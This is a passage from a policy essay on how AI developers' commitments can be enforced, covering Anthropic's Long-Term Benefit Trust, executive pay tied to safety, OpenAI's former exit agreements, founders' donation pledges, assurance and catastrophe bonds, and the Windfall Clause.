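There is a good case for something like this. Without it, four or five people who choose their own successors could indefinitely control a company worth more than $1 trillion. Nobody could remove them, even if they stopped caring about safety or blocked a release for poor reasons.

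However, Anthropic didn't publish the size of the majorities. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on AI Lab Watch, his website monitoring AI companies' safety practices. He wrote that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Without knowing the size of the majorities, outsiders couldn't tell whether an override would need nearly all stockholders or just a few large investors such as Amazon and Google. He also pointed out that stockholders might never have to use this power, because the trustees might avoid a confrontation if they knew it would end the trust.

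AI Lab Watch's later post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* supplied some of the missing numbers from an older version of the certificate. It gave two alternative voting thresholds for the later stage of the trust's growth. The first required separate votes by different groups of stockholders, including half of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The second required 85% of the votes of all stock that could vote on general matters, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares.

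Excluding non-voting shares matters for Stein-Perlman's worry about Amazon and Google, because it would leave them no formal say in whether the trust survived, despite their large financial stakes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and investors like them own 28 that carry no vote. The 85% then applies to the other 72 shares, so an override needs 61.2 of them, and anyone with more than 10.8 can block it.

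But those votes weren't enough to override the trust. AI Lab Watch read the certificate as preserving the Class T stock until the trust agreed to convert it. Stein-Perlman thought this reading "seems crazy" given what Anthropic had said about a failsafe. Loops read the September 2026 version much the same way. That version required both a supermajority of several classes and the trust's consent, and it had no provision for overriding the trust. Loops concluded that the failsafe had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

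Under Delaware law, a class of stock generally gets its own vote on any amendment that would damage its special rights, so other stockholders would struggle to abolish Class T by amending the certificate. A trust agreement could get around this by letting an outside majority replace the trustees or tell them how to vote, without changing the share itself.

### Founders and employees

Anthropic published the trust agreement on 26 October 2026, as one of 33 exhibits to its prospectus. Two days later, Mowshowitz concluded in his summary of the filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust.

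His summary doesn't give the vote threshold they would need to meet, but arithmetic narrows down how this might work. The table shows what would follow if Anthropic had kept a threshold like the older ones and applied it to the new general vote, in which Class F has 50.1% and Class A has 49.9%.

| Hypothetical rule for overriding the trust | Votes from Class F | Share of Class A votes also needed |
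|---|---|---|
| 75% of general votes | 50.1% | About 50% |
| 85% of general votes | 50.1% | About 70% |
| 85% of general votes, leaving out Class F | None | 85% |

Under the second rule, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points of the vote, which is about 70% of the 49.9 points held by Class A. Employees almost certainly couldn't supply that by themselves, given how much stock Anthropic has sold to investors. A plain 85% threshold therefore doesn't fit Mowshowitz's reading.

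Class E fits it much better. Popular AI says this employee stock carries votes on specified protections. If the trust is one of those protections, the founders and the employees could each vote as a group, and it wouldn't matter how many ordinary shares employees own. This is an inference. The exact votes are in the trust agreement and the new certificate, Exhibits 99.1 and 3.3 to the October filing.

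If Mowshowitz is right, the danger to the trust is no longer the one that worried Stein-Perlman. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported a similar criticism from Harvard Law before the terms were public. Outside investors now have less than half of the general vote, and Amazon and Google have none of it. Investors can still sell their shares, which would hurt, but they can't easily dissolve the trust without the founders' help.

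The trust is most needed when the founders, who run the company, want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks the founders would then need the employees on their side. OpenAI's staff faced a comparable choice in 2023 and overwhelmingly sided with Sam Altman against the board.

Anthropic's employees might behave differently from OpenAI's. Many of them joined because they were worried about AI, and a failed safety test would be a clearer issue to vote on than Altman's dismissal was. They can also express a view by voting, without threatening to resign. But most of them own stock whose price could fall if the trustees won. And employees who quit in protest and join a competitor such as OpenAI lose their Class E stock, and with it their vote.

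Still, the trust is harder to undo than Anthropic's own safety policy, which the board could rewrite quickly. Persuading several thousand employees to vote against an independent body would take time, and the reasons for the attempt would probably become public.

### What happens if the trust loses its share

Anthropic also planned for the possibility of the Class T stock disappearing or changing hands. It wrote in the prospectus that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to the Reuters story, directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit purpose if someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission acquired the stock.

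The company's legal purpose is a fairly weak substitute for the trust. As the MPower case showed, courts give directors of a public benefit corporation wide freedom to decide how to balance its interests. The trust was supposed to influence who those directors were. Without it, the company would keep its legal purpose, but nobody outside management and the founders would have the power to choose directors who took that purpose seriously.

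### Who can take the trust to court

Someone also has to be able to act if the trustees neglect their duties or Anthropic ignores the trust agreement. In 2023 the lawyers wrote only that the agreement could be enforced by the company and by stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough. According to Sharma, the filed version lets an outside investor or group enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for at least a year and keep that stake until the litigation ends.

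The 10% excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own, which makes it easier to reach than 10% of all votes. Reuters expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Subtracting Amazon and Google's 28%, which is non-voting, leaves about $1.08 trillion of voting stock, so a group would need about $108 billion of it. The true figure is a little lower because other partners also own non-voting shares. By contrast, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how it balances interests if they own $2 million of its stock.

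An investor who first bought shares in the offering couldn't qualify before November 2027. Even then, only the largest fund managers could hope to reach 10%, alone or together, and they rarely sue the companies they invest in. The rule prevents nuisance lawsuits, but it also excludes nearly everyone who might sue over safety concerns.

The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share have separate rights to enforce the agreement. The most useful of these is the trustees' right to sue if Anthropic refuses to follow it. But if the trustees became too friendly with management, the main parties able to complain would be the company and the founders, who would have little reason to. Members of the public cannot enforce the agreement.

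### How independent are the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They get no equity in the company, so unlike most people with influence over whether a model is released, they don't become richer when Anthropic releases a profitable one.

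Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors. Anthropic used that exemption to put Amodei on the committee. The notice gives management a chance to object before a new trustee joins, but not a veto.

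Trustees have also left quickly. Of the first five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, remains. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust. By August he had left to join Anthropic's management, as Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. His departure left three trustees while the company was preparing new voting stock for its founders.

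There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic while he was a trustee, and the company had good reasons to want him. But his move from the trust to the company shows a gap in the rule against financial interests. A trustee who owns no stock could still take a well-paid job at Anthropic later, and anyone hoping for one has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Barring trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave the trust would remove most of that incentive, but it might also make good trustees harder to find.

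The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. The original group included Christiano, a technical safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who runs RAND. The trust appointed Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, in 2025 and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. At the time of the listing, these three served with Shah, and the fifth position was vacant.

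Mowshowitz thinks that the LTBT "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its choices of directors support this view, since all four have mainly been executives or officials. They may be harder for a chief executive to pressure than a researcher would be. Bernanke has dealt with a financial crisis, and Hastings doesn't need the job. But if Anthropic's staff told them that a model had passed its tests, they would need others to tell them whether the tests were any good.

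### What the trust has done with its power

The trust has used its power most clearly to appoint directors and new trustees. It also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). According to an unconfirmed report, the trustees advised the company on the limited release of its Mythos model. Even if they did, management already wanted to restrict the model, so the advice would be little evidence of what happens when the trustees and management disagree.

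The trust is not known to have removed a director, refused to approve a risk report or publicly opposed management. It made no known objection in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The trust had chosen at least two of the directors at the time, Kreps and Hastings. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, since the arguments for it were respectable, or they may have won changes in private.

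The trust's silence is hard to interpret, because it would seldom need to dismiss anyone if management respected it or if it never asked for much. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has at least testified to two formal requests for a delay. Anthropic could provide similar evidence by publishing how often a risk report has needed the trust's approval and whether the trustees have ever sent one back.

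## Do executives or staff lose pay when safety fails?

Anthropic's trustees own no stock in the company, but the executives they oversee own a great deal of it. A board can tie executives' pay to safety so that they, and not only the shareholders, lose money when the company breaks a safety promise.

### Ways to put pay at risk

The simplest way to tie pay to safety is to base part of the annual bonus on a safety measure. A board might make 10% of a chief executive's bonus depend on whether the company finished its promised tests before each release. But the board settles the bonus within a year, and the harm from a bad release may take longer to appear.

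Because harm can take years to appear, a board can hold back some pay for several years and cancel it if something goes wrong in the meantime. It can also pay the money and demand it back later, which is called a clawback, but the executive may have spent it or may fight the demand in court. Wells Fargo, an American bank, did both after its staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. By 2017 its board had cancelled or recovered about $69 million of the former chief executive's pay and $67 million from the head of its branches. The board acted only after regulators had fined the bank and senators had questioned the chief executive in public.

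US stock exchanges have required listed companies to have a clawback policy since late 2023. If a company corrects its accounts, it must recover any executive bonuses from the previous three years that were based on the wrong figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule applies only to errors in the accounts, so it would not require a developer to recover bonuses for overstating the safety of a model.

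Pay can also be a debt, such as a fixed sum that the company will pay in ten years if it survives. Suppose an early release has a 95% chance of raising a company's value by 10% and a 5% chance of ruining it. An executive with $100 million in shares gains $4.5 million on average from the release. If half of that wealth were instead a fixed debt, the executive would gain only $5 million if the release went well but still lose $100 million if it ruined the company. On average, the executive would then lose $250,000 from the release.

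This works only if the disaster ruins the company. If a model helped someone start a pandemic and the company survived, the debt would keep its value, so the contract would have to name that kind of disaster as a reason for cancelling the debt.

### What a 10% weighting is worth

A chief executive with a target bonus of $7.5 million, 10% of which depends on safety, would lose $750,000 for failing completely on safety. If the executive also owned $500 million in shares, an early release that raised the share price by 1% would add $5 million to the value of those shares. A rise of just 0.15% would offset the lost bonus.

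| Value of the executive's shares | Rise in share price that makes up for losing $750,000 |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.5% |
| $500 million | 0.15% |
| $15 billion | 0.005% |

The last row could represent a founder who owns 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. For the executive with $500 million, safety would have to count for two-thirds of the bonus to cancel out the $5 million gain, even if the board were certain to notice the failure. If the board had a 50% chance of noticing, losing the whole bonus wouldn't be enough.

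### Microsoft's security rule

For the financial year that ended in June 2025, Microsoft set its chief executive, Satya Nadella, a $7.5 million bonus with a 10% weighting on cybersecurity. In 2023 a Chinese group had broken into Outlook email accounts, and a Russian group later got into the accounts of some of Microsoft's top executives. A US government review board sharply criticised the company's security culture in April 2024. The next month, Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in meeting security plans and milestones.

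Security would make up a third of each senior Microsoft leader's individual performance evaluation from July 2024, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024). The board's compensation committee would score the leaders, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft set to dock bosses' pay*. Ordinary employees' reviews would also cover security and could affect their pay, according to Neowin's *Microsoft now says employees will be graded on their cybersecurity contributions*.

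Security made up a third of each top executive's individual performance score, but that score decided only part of the cash bonus. The share was 30% for Nadella and 50% for the others, according to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. Security therefore counted for 10% of his bonus and about a sixth of theirs. It did not count toward his stock award, which had a target value of $50 million. Revenue growth at Xbox, the games business, made up 15% of the main score for that award. So about $7.5 million of Nadella's target pay depended on Xbox, ten times as much as depended on security.

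The biggest known cut came before the rule applied. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024 reports that Nadella qualified for a $10.66 million bonus that year, after the board scored his individual performance at 151.67% of target. He asked the directors to depart from the formula and pay him less because he felt personally accountable for security, and they paid him $5.2 million. He gave up more than $5 million, although his total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in stock. The formula hadn't penalised him for the breaches, and he might have received the full bonus if he hadn't asked for less.

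In the first year of the new rule, the board gave Nadella 140% for security out of a possible 200%, so he earned $1.05 million instead of the $750,000 target. Microsoft justified the score by citing the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, progress in all six areas of its security programme, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. These mostly measure effort, and a company can work hard on security and still be easy to break into. Nadella's overall score for individual performance was 151.67%, the same as before security had its own category. A score of zero for security would have cut his $96.4 million total pay by about 1%.

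His pay fell to $90.6 million the following year. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that a 5% drop in Xbox content revenue helped reduce his cash bonus.

Microsoft's clawback policy goes further than the stock exchange rule by letting the company's compensation committee recover pay from an executive who committed, knew about or was wilfully blind to a significant legal or compliance violation. But the committee doesn't have to act, and releasing a model in breach of a voluntary promise might not count as a violation.

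### What other AI developers reward

Microsoft's rule is somewhat relevant to AI safety because good cybersecurity makes a model's weights harder to steal. But no leading AI developer is publicly known to cut executives' pay for releasing a dangerous model or skipping a promised test. The evidence for this is firmest at Microsoft, which publishes the measures it uses to set executives' pay and how much each one counts. Its board praised Nadella for promoting "responsible AI innovation", but this was one of several points under culture and didn't count separately toward his pay.

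Anthropic paid Dario Amodei $18 million for 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). The board has promised him and Daniela Amodei more shares, some if they stay at the company and others tied to its stock market listing. Stanciuc mentions no safety condition, though a short news report may not cover every term. OpenAI is still private, so it doesn't have to publish how it sets executive pay.

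At some companies, a safety condition on bonuses would make little difference to top executives unless it also covered their shares. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has taken a salary of $1 and no bonus for years. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received $10.9 million in the latest year by the usual measure, most of it for his personal security. By a second official measure, which includes changes in the value of shares he hasn't yet received, the figure was $213.9 million.

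In 2019, Facebook (now Meta) added progress on "major social issues facing the internet" to the goals that determined staff bonuses. But the company graded its own progress, and it isn't clear that anyone lost money over a bad result.

### Evidence from mines, oil rigs, airlines and banks

Paying for safety can work when accidents are frequent and easy to count. Fox, Hopkins and Anger (1987) studied two American open-pit mines that rewarded workers for avoiding injuries and suggesting improvements by giving them trading stamps they could exchange for goods. Workers lost stamps if they or others in their group got hurt or failed to report an accident. Injuries that kept people off work fell sharply at both mines and stayed low for years, and the savings far exceeded the cost of the stamps. The mines started their schemes at different times, so an outside change is less likely to have caused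 both improvements. But the study covered only two mines, and the schemes rewarded miners rather than executives.

The penalty for hiding accidents was an important part of that design. In a 1999 study of industrial workplaces, Glenn Pransky and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, while 30% said they had lost work time or had their duties restricted because of one. Workers feared reprisals, and managers who wanted a record of no injuries had made reporting harder. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research on safety bonuses and found too little evidence to settle whether they suppress reports, though many of the experts it consulted suspected that bonuses for low injury rates do.

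A company can also have a good record on minor accidents just before a catastrophe. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, executives were on board to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for Transocean, the rig's owner. Transocean still called 2010 its best year for safety, because its overall accident figures had improved, and it paid its executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

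An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If it paid managers for keeping the number of failed danger tests low, they could run fewer tests or choose easier ones. The developer would do better to reward managers for completing tests on time and reporting the results, whatever they show, and to cancel their pay if they hid any.

Since the 1970s, aviation regulators have tried to encourage honesty by generally letting American pilots avoid a fine or suspension if they report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The system has collected more than a million reports, which help investigators find hazards before they cause deaths. Boeing put more money at stake after a panel blew off one of its airliners in January 2024, tying 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division to safety and quality. Its chief executive gave up a bonus of about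 $2.8 million, though his total pay for the previous year still came to almost $33 million.

The best evidence on paying executives in shares or debt comes from banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) compared large American banks in the 2008 financial crisis and found that those whose chief executives' interests were most closely aligned with shareholders' did no better, and possibly worse. Many of these executives lost large sums on their own shares, so they presumably hadn't seen the crash coming. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay before the crisis were less likely to get into serious trouble during it. Both studies compare banks that chose their own pay policies, so the pay may not have caused the results. Cautious banks may have preferred cautious contracts, and the executives who accepted them may already have been cautious.

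Clawbacks can also lead managers to replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. Chan and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks and found that managers manipulated their accounts less, but cut spending on things like research more to hit profit targets. The total amount of manipulation didn't fall. If an AI developer clawed back pay for one kind of safety failure, its managers might likewise take more risks elsewhere.

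### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements show that a developer can put staff equity at risk, but OpenAI used them to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he doubted OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

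As a penalty, this was better designed than most developers' safety promises. The loss was large, criticism was easy to detect, and OpenAI could impose the penalty itself without going to court. The penalty also made safety promises less reliable, because employees are often the first to know when a company breaks one. In the earlier example, where each step had a 0.8 chance of success, staff keeping quiet out of fear might halve the chance of discovery, which would cut the chance of a penalty from about 0.51 to 0.26.

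Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the provision with his signature on them, though he may have signed without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

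OpenAI gave up the threat within about a week of its exposure, so reputation (R in the earlier inequality) can sometimes influence a company quickly. It helped that the reversal delayed no product and that many of the people affected still worked there. The episode suggests that a developer could also write the opposite contract, in which executives would forfeit vested shares for concealing a failed safety test.

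### Anthropic's donation pledges

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give 80% of their shares in the company to charity. The company has separately pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to ABC News. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% would be worth $75 billion.

The founders' pledge reduces their personal gain from a hasty release, but the gain is still large. If a founder owned $15 billion in shares and an early release raised the share price by 1%, the founder would gain $150 million. Under the pledge, the founder would keep $30 million of that, 40 times the $750,000 at stake in the bonus example.

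The other $120 million might matter to the founder as well. Someone who wants to pay for vaccines or safety research has an unselfish reason to want a higher share price. Such a person may be more willing to gamble than someone who plans to spend the money on themselves, because a second billion dollars buys little extra comfort but could save about as many lives as the first. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away nearly all of his fortune, and he went to prison for fraud after gambling with customers' deposits. His case shows that a promise to donate doesn't guarantee caution, though there is no evidence that Anthropic's founders think as he did.

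It would also be hard to make the founders keep the pledge. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a promise of a future gift unless the recipient has relied on it, though some states enforce pledges to charity more readily. If a founder hasn't named a charity, nobody may have the right to sue. Investors could perhaps complain that a pledge in the prospectus was false when the founders made it, but changing one's mind later isn't fraud. The company's own pledge would be more secure if the company had already transferred the stock to an independent fund, which could sue to protect its property.

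A founder cannot take back shares given away irrevocably but may still control their votes, because a charity can let a founder vote its shares, as two charities have done for Dario Amodei. Neither pledge depends on how Anthropic treats safety. The founders would owe the same 80% even if the company released a dangerous model.

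## Could developers post bonds that they forfeit if they break a safety promise?

A company that posts an assurance bond deposits or guarantees a sum in advance, and forfeits it if it fails to meet a stated condition. Unlike the Anthropic founders' pledge to charity, the bond makes the loss depend on how the company behaves. Builders and mining companies have posted such bonds for decades, and their record shows fairly clearly what can go wrong.

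### Making the company prove it

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes a bond for activities whose environmental effects nobody yet understands. A company would deposit money equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage it might do, and the money would earn interest in escrow. The company would get the deposit back only if it could prove that the damage hadn't happened and wouldn't. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and compensate the victims.

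Suppose a factory owner wants to use a new solvent that might do up to $100 million of damage to a river. The owner deposits $100 million. Five years later, the owner's studies show that most of the solvent breaks down before it reaches the water, so the worst case is now $20 million and the owner gets $80 million back. The prospect of a refund gives the owner a reason to study the solvent's risks, whereas under ordinary regulation officials might have had to prove the solvent dangerous before they could act.

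The factory and the regulator might disagree about those studies. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, proposed that a quasi-judicial body settle such disputes using independent science, with the burden of proof on the company. This would suit AI quite well, since a developer usually knows much more about its model than any regulator.

### What happened with mine bonds

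Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine. Before they start, they must post a bond large enough to pay for the government to do the work if they don't. Officials can check many of the conditions by walking around the site. In West Virginia, land that is to become forest needs at least 500 woody plants per acre, and operators must show that the vegetation has survived for years before the job counts as finished.

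Coal mine operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). The money covered the required clean-up in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Officials hadn't yet worked out the cost in the rest. Among the bonds for which they had, about three in ten were too small.

Some operators had departed from the mining plan that officials used to set the bond, or had caused unanticipated water pollution. In other cases the bond was too low from the start. Costanza and Cornwell knew of mines where defaulting was cheaper than cleaning up.

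Regulators can ask for more money later, but it may be too late to collect it. In 2014 Utah's regulator decided that one mine's $445,000 bond should be about $195,000 larger. The operator had already stopped mining and filed for bankruptcy, and it never paid the difference. An official still expected the original sum to be enough.

Some states also let coal companies "self-bond", which means they deposit nothing and guarantee the clean-up with their own finances. A company could qualify with a net worth of $10 million, as long as its self-bonds didn't exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. In 2017 self-bonds made up $1.2 billion of the $10.2 billion in coal mine bonds. Three of the country's largest coal companies had filed for bankruptcy in the previous two years, and the Government Accountability Office recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

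The National Mining Association replied that GAO hadn't cited any self-bonded company that had failed to restore its land, Courthouse News reported. That is a fair point about the past, but a self-bond is least reliable when a company is failing, which is when the government needs it. Regulators also told GAO that it was hard to get a replacement from a company that no longer qualified for self-bonding. Self-bonding was already declining, and an environmental group quoted by McKim (2018) for Wyoming Public Media said it was 78% lower in 2018 than in 2015.

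Despite these faults, the bonds seem to have helped. Boyd, who reviewed American bonding rules across several industries, judged that they significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery. Resources' *Show Me the Money* largely credits stronger bond requirements for the better restoration of coal mines since 1977.

### Breaking a rule or causing harm

A coal company forfeits its bond if it leaves required work undone, even if nobody gets hurt. An AI developer could post a similar procedure bond and lose the money if it skipped certain tests before release. A harm bond would depend on the outcome instead. A factory would forfeit its deposit for poisoning a river, even if it had followed every rule, and an AI developer would lose its bond if its model helped someone carry out an attack.

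A developer can forfeit a procedure bond before anyone is hurt, but it might also complete every step and still release a dangerous model. A harm bond lets the developer choose its own precautions, which is useful when nobody is sure which tests work, but someone then has to trace the harm to the model.

The closest thing to a working procedure bond for AI covers agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or making payments. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the company providing an agent registers a promise, for example that the agent will email only people on a certain list. The company locks money in a program on a public blockchain and can't edit the promise afterwards.

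As the agent works, software records its actions and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, which would expose any later changes. A user who suspects a breach files a claim with a deposit, which they lose if they are wrong. The company then has three days to give an independent verifier the full record. If the record is missing or doesn't match the fingerprint, the user wins. A bond for a leading developer could usefully copy this rule, because the developer would hold most of the evidence against itself.

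In tests on three sets of tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. That rose to 79.8% after Hua and colleagues made the agents record permissions more clearly. The false alarm rate was about 7%. These are respectable results for a prototype, but the system handles only rules that a computer can check, and it relies on the company to install the recording software honestly.

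### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers sell catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of rare disasters. The industry began selling them in response to Hurricane Andrew, which contributed to the failure of numerous insurers in 1992. Investors put up money and earn high interest, but if a defined disaster happens, the insurer uses some or all of their money to pay claims. By mid-2026 investors had $65.5 billion at risk in these bonds, according to *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026).

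AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Its author, Daniel Reti, runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He estimates that a developer would pay investors 10% to 14% of the covered sum each year. At that rate, five developers each paying $10 million a year could together buy $350 million to $500 million of cover.

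This bond is a weak way to make a developer keep its word, because after a disaster the investors lose their money while the developer is protected. To address this, Reti proposes an independent safety index that would make careless developers pay more. But if a bad score raised the price of $100 million of cover from 10% to 14%, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, which would hardly affect a decision about a release worth $2 billion. The bond would be more useful for compensating victims, and its price would show how dangerous investors thought the developer was.

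Investors also need to know what would trigger the loss of their money. Reti suggests that the trigger could be a court award, a measurable event (such as an AI gaining access to resources above some threshold) or a total for AI-related losses across the industry. Court awards are accurate but slow, and an industry-wide total would make careful developers help pay for losses caused by careless ones. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) would let each developer define its own trigger, and predicts that investors would demand more interest if the definition were too vague or too narrow. That may be right about vague definitions, but investors have reason to prefer a narrow trigger because they lose money when it occurs.

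No market in AI catastrophe bonds has formed, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes to the lack of an accepted payout trigger. Wind speed is a reasonable guide to hurricane damage, but an outage at an AI company may be a poor guide to what its customers lost.

### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, a developer would sign a contract, well before it was extremely rich, to give away part of any extreme profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, outlined the idea, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) published the full report that January. The amount would depend on the developer's annual profits as a share of the world's total output:

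| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the developer gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion that year. For a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of ever earning that much, they estimate the expected cost of signing at only about $649 million in present value. The clause is therefore easiest to sign when a windfall seems unlikely.

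The clause isn't a penalty, because the developer would owe the money however safe its models were. Like OpenAI's old profit cap, it reduces the gain from breaking a safety promise, and only for a company that is already enormously profitable. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company with annual profits below $120 billion would keep all of the $2 billion from an early release, while one with profits above $1.2 trillion would give up $400 million of it.

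The effect on a race might be larger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) found that when no company has a clear lead, a windfall clause adopted early can in theory make all of them fully safe and leave each better off on average, presumably because winning matters less when the winner has to share the profits. The result comes from a simple model of a race that assumes the winner pays.

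*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that a developer that has promised to donate windfall profits would often do better by breaking the contract when a windfall is close. A judge might dismiss the lost donations as too speculative to count. The developer could also sell its technology to an outsider who never signed the contract, and courts generally won't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith.

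| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays | Who benefits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deposit (Hua and colleagues) | The agent breaks a registered rule | The company providing the agent | The user who reports the breach | An independent verifier, then automatic payment |
| Catastrophe bond (AI Frontiers) | A court award, a measurable event or industry-wide losses | Investors, who receive interest from the developer | The developer, and through it the victims | The separate company that holds the investors' money |
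| Windfall Clause (O'Keefe and colleagues) | Annual profits above 0.1% of world output | The developer | Humanity in general | A court, if the other party to the contract sues |

### A bond for outside testing

Unlike any of these, a procedure bond could directly penalise a developer for skipping a promised safety test. Suppose a developer promises not to release a new model until an outside laboratory has finished a month of agreed tests. Assume also that skipping the tests, and so releasing a month earlier, is worth $1 billion to the developer. That figure is a guess, and the true value would vary a lot between companies and from month to month.

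If the developer has nothing else to lose, the bond must be at least $1 billion divided by the chance of forfeiture to remove the temptation to cheat. That chance depends on how the developer cheats and how clearly the promise is worded. The chances below are also assumptions.

| What the developer does | Someone discovers it | The judge agrees | Someone collects | Chance of forfeiture | Smallest bond |
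|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model before the laboratory reports | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | $1.2 billion |
| Has the laboratory test a different version | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.38 | $2.6 billion |
| Breaks a vaguer promise to test "adequately" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.26 | $3.9 billion |

A $3 billion bond would be far more than enough to deter an early release, and barely enough to deter a switch of models. It would be too small to deter a developer from breaking the vaguer promise.

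A $3 billion bond would tie up money that a fast-growing AI developer could otherwise invest in its business. If that investment would earn 10%, the rate O'Keefe and colleagues used for internet software firms, and the deposit earned 4%, the bond would cost the developer $180 million a year, or $45 million per release with four releases a year. Costanza and Cornwell expected tied-up money to cost companies very little on average, because the deposit earns interest. The developer could instead pay a surety company to guarantee the sum. Costanza and Cornwell gave the usual fee as 1% to 5%, which here would be $30 million to $150 million a year. A surety normally recovers what it pays from the company that defaulted, so the developer would still have $3 billion to lose.

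Posting the bond for only a month or two around each release would be much cheaper, but the developer could then decline to post it for a model it wanted to rush. Keeping the bond posted at all times and requiring a year's notice to withdraw it would prevent this.

Someone independent has to decide whether the developer kept its promise. The developer and a regulator could agree in advance on a panel of three experts, paid from the escrow account. The laboratory would keep a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, and the panel would compare it with the model the developer released. Developers often adjust a model in the last weeks before release, so the terms would have to specify how much retesting a small change requires. As in Hua and colleagues' system, missing records would count against the developer.

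The panel and the laboratory shouldn't receive any of the forfeited money, so that they stay impartial. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models a harm bond for companies that run AI agents, the forfeited money is destroyed. Even an impartial panel could make expensive mistakes. If it wrongly found a breach in 1% of honest releases, each release would cost an honest developer $30 million on average. At the 7% rate of false alarms in Hua and colleagues' tests, the average cost would be $210 million.

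A court might also refuse to enforce a private contract for such a bond. English judges do not enforce a penalty that is "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest, and American courts have a similar rule. A laboratory that lost one month's testing work would struggle to justify a $3 billion forfeit. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring the bond, as Congress did for coal mines.

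### Could a bond survive the hard cases?

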